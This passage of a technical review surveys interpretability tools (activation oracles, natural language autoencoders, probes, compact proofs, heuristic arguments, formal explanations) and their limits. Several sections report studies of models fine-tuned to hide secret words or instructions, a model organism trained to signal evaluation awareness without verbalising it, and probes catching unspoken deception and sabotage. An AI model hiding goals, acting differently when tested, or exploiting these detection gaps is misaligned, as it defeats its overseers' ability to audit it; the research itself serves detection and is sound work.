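| Answer yes or no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true | 336,000 |
| Answer questions about the instructions an assistant has received, such as what tone it should use | 64,000 |

The first task needs no human labels because the answers come from the text. The activations came from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. The team built oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, using a somewhat different method for Haiku. Training took about 10 hours on one GPU for Qwen and 90 GPU-hours for Llama.

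### Tests outside the training data

An oracle is most useful if it can report something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on fine-tuned versions of the target models, although the oracles had been trained only on the original versions. Some of the fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Others followed a hidden instruction given to them in code. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

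The team also tested whether oracles could identify which gender a model attributed to its user, and what additional training had changed in a model. The oracles matched or beat the earlier interpretability methods on all four tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. Using an oracle took one question, while the earlier methods often needed several hand-tuned steps.

In another test, models learned invented facts about 100 fictional people and then received only a person's name. The oracles had to answer questions about details such as the person's favourite food. Those for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Haiku 35%. Untrained copies of the open models were right about 5% of the time. The open models themselves answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of the facts the models could recall. The oracles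 also tended to answer even when they had little information, because their training had not taught them to express uncertainty.

### Vague answers and guesses from the text

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) applied the published Qwen oracles to tasks related to AI safety. The oracles answered 77 questions about models solving problems in mathematics, physics and logic, and 49.4% of the answers were too vague or generic to be useful. An answer such as "the model is unsure about its calculation" is hard to refute and gives the user little information.

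Even a specific answer may be a guess based on text the oracle has recovered from the activations, since oracles spend most of their training reconstructing nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. To test for it, they gave a model either complete problems or problems missing a necessary fact, and found 54 fragments of reasoning that could occur with both. The words were identical, but the model's activations differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions of 53 fragments, and it never correctly identified the missing information.

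An oracle's answers can also draw on its own training. The oracle sometimes gave more information about topics that Chinese models censor when it received no activations. Running an oracle without activations is therefore a useful control.

Not all the results were negative. When the researchers weakly pushed a model's activations towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the output did not. Some poor scores come from the way people read the oracle's answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that Qwen oracles often say "no" by default. On one test of whether a user's opinion had influenced a model, an oracle's yes or no answers were right only half the time, but its probability for "yes" relative to "no" was usually higher when "yes" was correct. The AUC, the chance that a random positive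 case scores higher than a random negative one, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Training better oracles

Bauer and colleagues blamed much of the vagueness on the training questions about an assistant's instructions, since the activations often didn't contain the answers. They replaced these questions with ones written by a language model. This model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the activations there.

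This raised the oracle's score on AObench, the team's new set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.310, where guessing scores 0. Using five neighbouring layers, training on text the target had written, and inserting the activations more strongly brought the score to 0.435. Answers became more specific, and the stronger insertion raised a score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal but the gains in ease of use as substantial. The improved oracles still often make things up, and in many cases a user could learn as much by reading the target model's reasoning. Additional training on narrow tasks did not make the oracles outperform simple linear probes.

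### Which confidence measures work

A user who can't check an answer needs some idea of how likely it is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five measures of confidence on the secret word task, where every right answer is known, using 6,000 samples per oracle for each measure. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

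| Confidence measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.813 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Scores for 20 candidate words | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

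The confidence number that the oracle writes is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The probabilities the oracle assigns to words are more informative. For the second row, the program prompts the oracle for its confidence and measures the probability of the reply "very high" instead of letting it write freely.

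To measure agreement, the program runs the same question 20 times with some randomness and calculates the share of responses that give the most common answer. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

The best measure requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown hidden goal does not have. The program computes the oracle's probability for each of the 20 candidate words and picks the most probable one. This raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. When the oracle answered in free text, generic words such as "secret" had taken probability away from the right word.

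A measure can rank answers well and still misestimate how often they are correct. Among the free-text measures, agreement also gave the most reliable estimates of how often answers were correct, once Torrielli and colleagues had adjusted the amount of randomness. Five secret words with known answers were enough to make that adjustment.

Bauer and colleagues asked each question about a secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the answers. It works well for finding a few reliable leads. It is less suitable for ruling out a suspicion about a model, because the relevant information might be among the discarded answers.

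### Oracles that learn not to report something

Bersia and Gaintseva trained some oracles on the ordinary Qwen3-8B and others on the copies with secret words, then asked each oracle to name the secret. The oracles trained on the ordinary model did better, even though the others had learned from the model they were examining.

In the clearest case, oracles trained on the ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. Every oracle did worse on copies that refused to talk about their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller there. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

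A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, but the later layers made the oracle less likely to output it. The word's probability recovered most when the researchers removed the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23. The oracle may have learned not to use the secret because it was always present in the training activations but never helped with the answer.

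An oracle trained on a model with a hidden flaw may fail to detect that flaw, which is a problem for auditors. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports the same difficulty with oracles trained from models that already had an odd behaviour. Training an oracle on an earlier version without the flaw would help, but some unwanted behaviours arise during the first stage of training, so there may be no such version.

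### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in prose, and a second model has to reconstruct the activations from that description. Because it needs no question, it can't build a plausible answer from hints in the question, as an oracle can. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their autoencoders into oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores by about 10%.

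Natural language autoencoders are usually scored on how well they recover activations from their text descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, and that it may still describe them badly. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one early system's descriptions picked out the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

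Before the main training, a natural language autoencoder learns from example descriptions written by another language model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which that model was asked to write false descriptions. The resulting autoencoder accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for one trained on normal examples, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and that may be most of what the second model needs to reconstruct the activations.

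The normal autoencoder was not very truthful either. Only 7.6% of its statements were plausible at the end of training, down from 21% at the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had much better results with Claude Opus 4.6. In their work, 64% of the statements about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of those about details were.

Other scores measure truth and usefulness separately. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) splits descriptions into single claims and checks them against the text. For four published autoencoders, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. But a language model that saw only the description could choose the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name, and the description correctly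 indicated that a real name was coming but gave several wrong ones.

As training improved the recovery of activations, false claims became more common. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations rather than predicting a single point. It kept much of the gain in usefulness with a smaller increase in false claims.

Checking claims against the text can't settle whether a description is right about a plan or belief that the model never wrote down, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used interventions. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded, then asked for an odd one, and it usually gave an even number. They edited the description of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations.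 The model then gave odd numbers more often. Because the edit didn't name any particular number, this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

### The same kind of question, with and without a specification

A user can ask a verifier whether any input in a given region changes the network's classification. For a photograph, this is the robustness question from the earlier sections, and its specification is exact. If the verifier wrongly answers yes, the user can find the error by running the network on the image it supplies. A wrong no may go unnoticed until someone checks the proof or finds an image that does change the classification.

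Suppose a user gives an oracle activations from a target language model and asks, "Does the model believe it is being tested here?" A wrong yes might be a guess based on text that looks like an exam. A wrong no might occur because the oracle can't detect the belief or because the activations came from the wrong layer. Torrielli and colleagues found that one oracle named the secret word in 41% of cases with activations from three quarters of the way through the target, but in only 6% with activations from the middle. Either wrong answer would look like any other sentence, and running the target again might not expose the mistake, because none of the target's outputs is by definition its belief.

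The question has no agreed specification because people can define "believes" in several ways, which give different results. One could measure what the model says unprompted, what it says when asked, or how its behaviour changes when it has reason to expect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute in which the first two measures ranked two models in opposite orders. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

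Donnelly and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about models that print the sign § when they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught it to print the sign without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The researchers then used the sign as a label to test an oracle, ten probes, and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words. None of these reliably predicted whether the sign would appear.

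This is a poor result for the oracle, which was asked almost exactly the question it was meant to answer. But the sign is only a stand-in for belief. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU, a standard exam for language models, but in only 5.0% of replies to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the instructions stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. Without that statement, the model may have rarely recognised HarmBench as a test, or it may have recognised the test but left out the sign.

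Results may be better for other questions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that a model does not put into words.

Another approach is to change something that should affect the belief and see whether the tool's answers also change. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, their autoencoder's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned testing less often, or no more often, on all eleven tests. Pushing the activations towards or away from awareness of testing also had the expected effects. These results support using the descriptions to compare situations, but the researchers warn that a 20% rate of such mentions does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

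A user could also ask a precise question instead, such as whether a probe's score p stays above ½ for every input in a region. If the network and probe were small enough, a verifier could answer this with a proof or a counterexample. A proof would show that p stays above ½ throughout the region, but not whether p measures belief.

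## Using an understanding of the network to shorten a proof

A commenter on Filan's post claimed that more transparency makes verification easier. This is true of the four-unit network from the earlier sections, where a reader who notices the two opposite pairs needs to check only four of the 16 on-off patterns. With 20 such pairs, the number of patterns to check would fall from about a trillion to about a million.

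Training would rarely produce such exact pairs. Suppose the sum inside each unit differs from the ideal by up to 0.01, in a way nobody can explain. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the four errors can raise the output by at most 0.04. The reader can still prove a limit of 1.04, instead of 1, without knowing anything else about the errors.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this kind of argument on trained transformers.

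### A transformer that finds the largest number

The team trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention layer and no ReLU units. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The team used four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which it could still try every input.

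Each proof shows that the model is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. It consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The argument is short, so almost all of the proof's length is the record of the program's run on a particular model. The team therefore measured length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

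To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the models solve the task. An attention layer gives each number in the sequence a share of attention, then adds up the numbers' effects on the output, weighted by these shares. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, wherever the two appear in the sequence. The layer then copies what it attends to, so attention to 21 mainly raises the score of the answer 21.

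For the sequence 5, 20, 21, 10, the number 21 gets about 77% of the attention and 20 gets almost all the rest. Attending fully to a number puts that number's score about 22 points above the others on average, so 21 scores about 12 points higher than 20. The last number also affects the scores through a path that bypasses the attention layer, but this effect is small. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of sequences contain no larger number.

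### From the mechanism to a bound

The most obvious proof, brute force, runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

A shorter proof only considers sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the sequence 12, 7, 40, 25. Attention mixes the effects of 12 and 7, so their joint effect lies between that of two 12s and that of two 7s. If the model is right on both 12, 12, 40, 25 and 7, 7, 40, 25, it is also right on the original sequence. The proof also assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly affects these models' output. This leaves at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations, with a few variants of each. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

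The sub-cubic proofs use pessimal ablation to avoid going through all the combinations of three numbers. A pessimal ablation replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the most harmful values it could take, whereas an ordinary ablation might use zeros or averages. If the model would still be right with the most harmful values, it is certainly right with the real ones. Otherwise, the proof counts the model as wrong on that input, although it may be right. The bound is therefore always valid, but it may be far too low.

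For example, a sub-cubic proof assumes that the direct path always has the most harmful effect any last number could produce, instead of calculating the effect for each pair of largest and last numbers. Another step of the same proof may assume a different last number, so the proof may cover a combination that can't occur.

Understanding the network better can prevent some of this waste. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the margin of the right answer, and both depend on a number y. If y is 1, they contribute 0 and 10, and if y is 2, they contribute 10 and 0. The total is always 10, but adding the worst value of each part gives a bound of 0. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can add its average for each y to the first part before finding the worst case, which gives the correct bound of 10. This trick doubled the average bound of the sub-cubic proof without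 noticeably increasing the number of operations.

The team compared 102 strategies in all. The bounds in the table are averages over the 151 models. Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters that someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation were right.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
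| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic for attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Quadratic for attention and the direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof strongly supports the commenter's claim. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right.

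The quadratic proofs use cruder approximations, which should make the computation grow more slowly with the range of numbers. At this size, the approximations weaken the bound without saving a noticeable number of operations. All the proofs in the lower part of the table still multiply out the matrices that do the copying, which takes a lot of computation. Gross and colleagues could not shorten this step, partly, they think, because they don't understand in detail how the model stores the copying rule in so few dimensions.

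Growth rates matter more for larger models. If the vocabulary were a language model's 150,000 tokens instead of 64 numbers, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens but only about 2 × 10¹⁰ pairs.

The tightness of the bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted each model. Some proofs treated attention as if it depended only on the size of a number. These proofs had the same length, but they gave tighter bounds for models in which this was closer to the truth.

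### Why small errors ruin the bound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together. In the product, one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can therefore replace the product with this pattern and introduce only a small error. But multiplying the matrices is itself one of the steps that takes a lot of computation. To avoid it, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. The errors were again small, but nobody knew how they would combine, so the proof had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was many times the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy trivial.

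The gap between the typical and worst-case total error grows with the number of errors. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, most of them cancel and the total is typically around 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors cancel. The obvious way to show this is to calculate every error, which is the work the short proof was supposed to avoid.

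Depth makes this worse. Suppose that each layer of a network adds an error of up to 0.01 and can at most double the errors it receives. After 20 layers, the worst-case error is

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹) ≈ 10,486,

which is useless even if the real error is tiny. Large language models have many more layers than this, and far more units in each.

More interpretability research would help if the errors had a structure that nobody had noticed yet. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases they don't, and that there is no short explanation for why the errors don't build up. If they are right, a person could understand everything the network learned in training and still be unable to turn that understanding into a useful proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but say that applying them to much larger models is an open problem.

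### Proofs as a test of explanations

For small models, a compact proof is most useful as a test of whether someone has understood the model. *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (March 2025), an episode of Filan's AI safety research podcast AXRP, presents the method as a check on whether interpretability is working.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to examine the two contradictory explanations mentioned in an earlier section. The networks receive two permutations, or ways of rearranging some objects, and must output the permutation that results from combining them. With five objects there are 120 permutations and 14,400 possible pairs.

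The team found a structure that both earlier explanations had missed. In an idealised version of the network, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how that answer is related to the right one. If the idealised network is right about one pair, it is therefore right about every pair, so a single run is enough to check it. The proof then calculates, for each pair, how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones, and counts the pair as correct if

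margin of the right answer in the ideal network > largest possible difference between the two networks.

If the idealised network is right by a margin of 5 and the real network's margin differs by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The program that computes the bound takes the explanation as an input but does not rely on it being correct. A wrong explanation produces an idealised network too far from the real one, which lowers the bound but never makes it false. People or AI systems can therefore propose explanations without first showing that they are correct.

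Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on this task. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. In many of these failures, they inspected the network and found that it departed from their explanation, for example because it lacked some of the expected units. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

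The researchers also built a proof from one of the earlier explanations, in which each unit treats certain groups of permutations alike, but it never guaranteed more than 0%. The explanation's proposers had supported it with interventions on the network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where the explanation could not be right. A tight bound was much stronger evidence for an explanation here than a successful intervention. A bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation, because the proof's writer may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about what the explanation left open.

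Another standard test is modular addition, in which a network adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Earlier explanations of these networks treated the layer of ReLU units as a black box or listed what it did for every input, which does not shorten a proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the layer approximates an integral by a sum, and uses this to bound the network's error in linear time.

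All these networks are tiny, and somebody had to devise a proof by hand for each kind. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations in many layers at once. The method tracks these features from layer to layer and adds up the possible errors, much as in the example with 20 layers.

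One source of error is that features interact inside a unit. If one feature contributes 3 to a unit's sum and another contributes −2, the unit outputs 1. A proof that uses only the strongest feature would give 3, so it has to allow for an error of 2. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up on average only 30% of the total contributions to a unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

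The recipe removes some of the labour of writing proofs and gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of units, but accumulated error makes the bound for the whole model meaningless. A paper by Jaburi, Mehta and others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed as forthcoming in 2025, proposes fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. This could reduce the errors, but as with certified training, the guarantee would apply to a changed network. Researchers can also use verifiers directly for interpretability, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits with provable guarantees.

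### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with the accumulating errors is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded and that funded their project, takes this approach. ARC studies heuristic arguments, which give a reasoned estimate instead of a guaranteed limit. Such an argument typically starts by treating quantities as unrelated, and the estimate is corrected whenever someone points out a connection between them. For the 10,000 errors, the estimated total would be around 1 unless there was a reason to think that the errors tended to go in the same direction.

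The four-unit network shows how this works. Suppose that both inputs are random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and we want the average output. The sum inside each unit then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/6. If we treat it as normally distributed, the average output of a ReLU is

√(1/6) / √(2π) ≈ 0.163,

and the four units together give 0.651. The true average is 2/3, so the estimate is about 2% too low, because the sums are not quite normally distributed. We never had to run the network, and random sampling would typically need about 240 runs to get this close. But the calculation doesn't come with a limit on its own error, as a proof would.

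This kind of estimate also differs from sampling in what it assumes about unexamined cases. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, gives an example from number theory. Each number up to 2³⁰ is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average of these values. Suppose that 490 of 1,000 examined numbers get +1 and 510 get −1. A sampler would assume that the remaining numbers resemble these and estimate the average at −0.02. The heuristic estimate assumes that the remaining values cancel out, so the total is −20 and the average is about −0.00000002.

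This matters for safety because a network might behave well on every input people try but badly on a rare one. Sampling relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, which ARC's methods are meant to avoid.

ARC's main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a network made only of ordinary layers of units. The method describes the distribution of activations in each layer with numbers called cumulants, and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. Higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal, so including them reduces errors like the one in the four-unit example.

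The team proved that, for random networks of fixed depth, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width when the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

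The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers used it to estimate how often one of the network's final sums would exceed 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. That few runs give almost no information about an event with a probability of one in half a million, but the method's estimates for events that rare were typically within 30% of the truth. It still beat all the alternatives for events many times rarer.

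These networks were untrained, with random weights. The theorem guarantees good estimates on average over random networks, but not for any particular network, and training makes a network's weights very different from random ones. An earlier ARC project did study small transformers, with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using these models' internals were better than simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then turned to random networks to develop the theory.

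For trained networks, ARC hopes to watch the training process, record each structure as it forms, and pass this information to the estimator. According to the 2026 overview, however, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The contribution needed from interpretability is therefore still missing.

An estimate that treats a network's parts as unrelated would miss harmful behaviour that several harmless-looking parts produce together. This would matter most for a network that behaves deceptively. ARC conjectures that every such surprise has a structural explanation, which could be added to the estimate once someone finds it. However, a defender would need the explanation before the failure happens. ARC recently launched a contest to improve on its methods for the simpler problem of random networks.

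### What AI provers can and can't shorten

AI systems that write proofs make compact proofs easier to find. To find one, someone has to understand the network, design a program that computes a bound, and prove that the program is correct. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies the key obstacle to scaling as having to do this by hand for every model and task. In the seminar talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross said that people would need formal proofs to trust a system that discovers explanations automatically. An AI system could propose thousands of explanations and proofs, and a simple checker could reject the faulty ones.

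People have begun to use AI in this way, as Murray did for the floating-point certificates for trained image classifiers. The division of work is the same as in the transformer experiment. AI helped prove a general theorem about a class of networks, and an ordinary program does the calculations for each network.

Writing the theorem faster does not shorten those calculations. For a given network, property and set of proof rules, the shortest proof has a fixed length, however clever the prover is. If the shortest proof that a large model is 95% accurate had 10³⁰ steps, no AI system could write it out and no computer could check it.

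The shortest known proof may be much longer than the shortest possible one, and a good prover could narrow that gap. Before anyone understood the transformers that find the largest number, the only available proof took 2⁴⁷ operations. Understanding them reduced this to 2²⁵ with little loss, and an AI system might find a proof that is shorter still, or one that keeps the bound high with 2²¹ operations. Whether the same is possible for a large language model depends on whether its errors have structure left to find. If they don't, developers will have to change the network, prove something weaker, or accept an estimate.

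## Proving that an explanation is faithful

A compact proof uses an explanation to prove something about a network. People can also use a verifier to check the explanation itself, but only if it is stated as a precise claim, such as "these inputs alone fix the label" or "this part of the network gives nearly the same output as the whole".

### Inputs that fix a decision

The four-unit network from the earlier sections outputs twice the larger of |x₁ − ½| and |x₂ − ½|, and a point is "outer" if the output is above ½. The point (0.9, 0.4) has output 0.8, so it is outer. Someone might explain this by pointing out that x₁ is far from the middle. The precise version is that x₁ = 0.9 guarantees the label whatever x₂ is, which gives the query

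for every x with x₁ = 0.9 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1: y > ½.

A verifier can prove this, since the output is at least 0.8 whenever x₁ = 0.9. The same claim about x₂ = 0.4 is false. A counterexample is (0.5, 0.4), where the output is 0.2.

An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision in this way. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) showed how to compute one for any model that a solver can reason about. The full set of inputs is always an abductive explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. The program starts with every input fixed, then frees them one at a time and uses the solver to check whether the decision could now change. If it could, the program fixes that input again. Otherwise, the input stays free. An image with 784 pixels therefore needs 784 solver queries.

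The result is minimal, meaning that freeing any further input would break the guarantee. One pass is enough because a counterexample that prevents the program from freeing an input still applies after the program frees others.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that a minimal explanation need not be the only one. At (0.9, 0.1), for example, either input alone guarantees the label "outer". A minimal explanation also need not be the smallest, which *FAME* (2026) calls a minimum explanation. Finding the smallest can take exponentially many queries, and it may be only slightly smaller. On a set of breast cancer records with nine inputs, Ignatiev and colleagues found that minimal explanations contained 5.15 inputs on average and the smallest ones 4.86.

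The experiments also included networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that distinguished between two handwritten digits. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and contained 64% of the pixels on average. The search for a smallest explanation never finished within an hour.

When the program checked the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it let those at the top of the image vary and kept those at the bottom as the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues conceded that such an explanation is logically correct but may give a user no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave a different explanation of the same decision, which was perhaps more helpful but equally correct, so the solver can't be used to decide which is better.

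### One verifier query per pixel

These explanations are large partly because the free pixels can take any value. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, let each free pixel change by at most ε. If a is the original image and A is the set of fixed pixels, the query is

for every x with xᵢ = aᵢ at the pixels in A and |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε at the others: x gets the same label as a.

This is the usual robustness query with some of the pixels held still, so any robustness verifier can answer it.

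The paper gives an example with nine pixels. The verifier proves that pixels 1, 2 and 3 can all change together without affecting the label. When pixel 4 is also allowed to change, the verifier finds a counterexample, so pixel 4 stays fixed. The same happens with pixel 5. Pixels 6, 7 and 9 can be freed too, but pixel 8 has to stay fixed. The explanation consists of the fixed pixels, 4, 5 and 8. For each of them, the user also gets the counterexample, an image with a different label in which only that pixel and some of the free ones have changed.

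VeriX measures how much each pixel affects the network's score, then tries to free the least influential pixels first. On handwritten digits, with ε at 5% of the brightness range, its explanations averaged 181 pixels and took almost three minutes each. Trying the pixels in random order gave an average of 294. Anchors, an older method that selects image segments without a proof, took 13 seconds but kept 495 pixels.

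Wu and colleagues also tested 100 of the Anchors explanations by overlaying each on 1,000 other images. Only 37 kept their label on all 1,000. The comparison with VeriX is uneven, however, because VeriX's guarantees don't cover changes that large.

Some of the pixels VeriX keeps belong to the black background. A "2" remains a "2" partly because certain pixels to its left are black, whereas they would be white in a "0". A person who looked only at the white strokes would miss this.

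If the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel fixed. An incomplete verifier therefore produces explanations that are still correct but larger than necessary. On the digits, using an incomplete verifier increased explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels but cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds.

The choice of ε matters at least as much. With ε at 1%, no permitted change to one image of a "0" could alter the label, so the explanation contained no pixels. Larger values of ε gave larger explanations. A reader who sees the highlighted pixels but not ε can't tell whether a small set means that the network relies on few pixels or that the permitted change was tiny.

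Later methods are faster and produce smaller explanations. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) improves on VeriX in both respects. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose range of outputs always includes the original's output. A set of inputs that guarantees the decision in the smaller network therefore guarantees it in the original too.

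### Certifying a circuit

An abductive explanation concerns only a network's inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply the same approach to circuits inside the network. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it on some examples and checking that the output hardly changes. A circuit can pass this test and still fail on inputs very close to those examples, so Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to check a whole region of inputs.

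They define two properties. A circuit C is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the whole network's output throughout the region, with everything outside C set to a constant, usually zero:

|f_C(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region.

In the earlier four-unit network, the circuit consisting of the unit h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is not input-robust for δ = 0.35 if each input can move by 0.1 from (0.9, 0.4). At (0.9, 0.4) itself, the circuit outputs 0.5 and the network 0.8, a difference within δ. But the region includes (1, 0.5), where the circuit still outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 1. Adding h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) makes the circuit match the network exactly throughout the region, because the other two units are off there.

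Setting units to zero has a drawback, since zero may be a value that they never take on such inputs. A patching-robust circuit has to pass a different test. The circuit processes the original example a, while every unit outside it takes the activation it has when the whole network processes some other input z from the region. The requirement is

|f_C(a, with the rest taken from z) − f(a)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

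The single unit h₁ passes this test. Its activation stays at 0.5, and h₃ can take any value from 0.1 to 0.5, so the total is between 0.6 and 1, always within 0.2 of the true output of 0.8.

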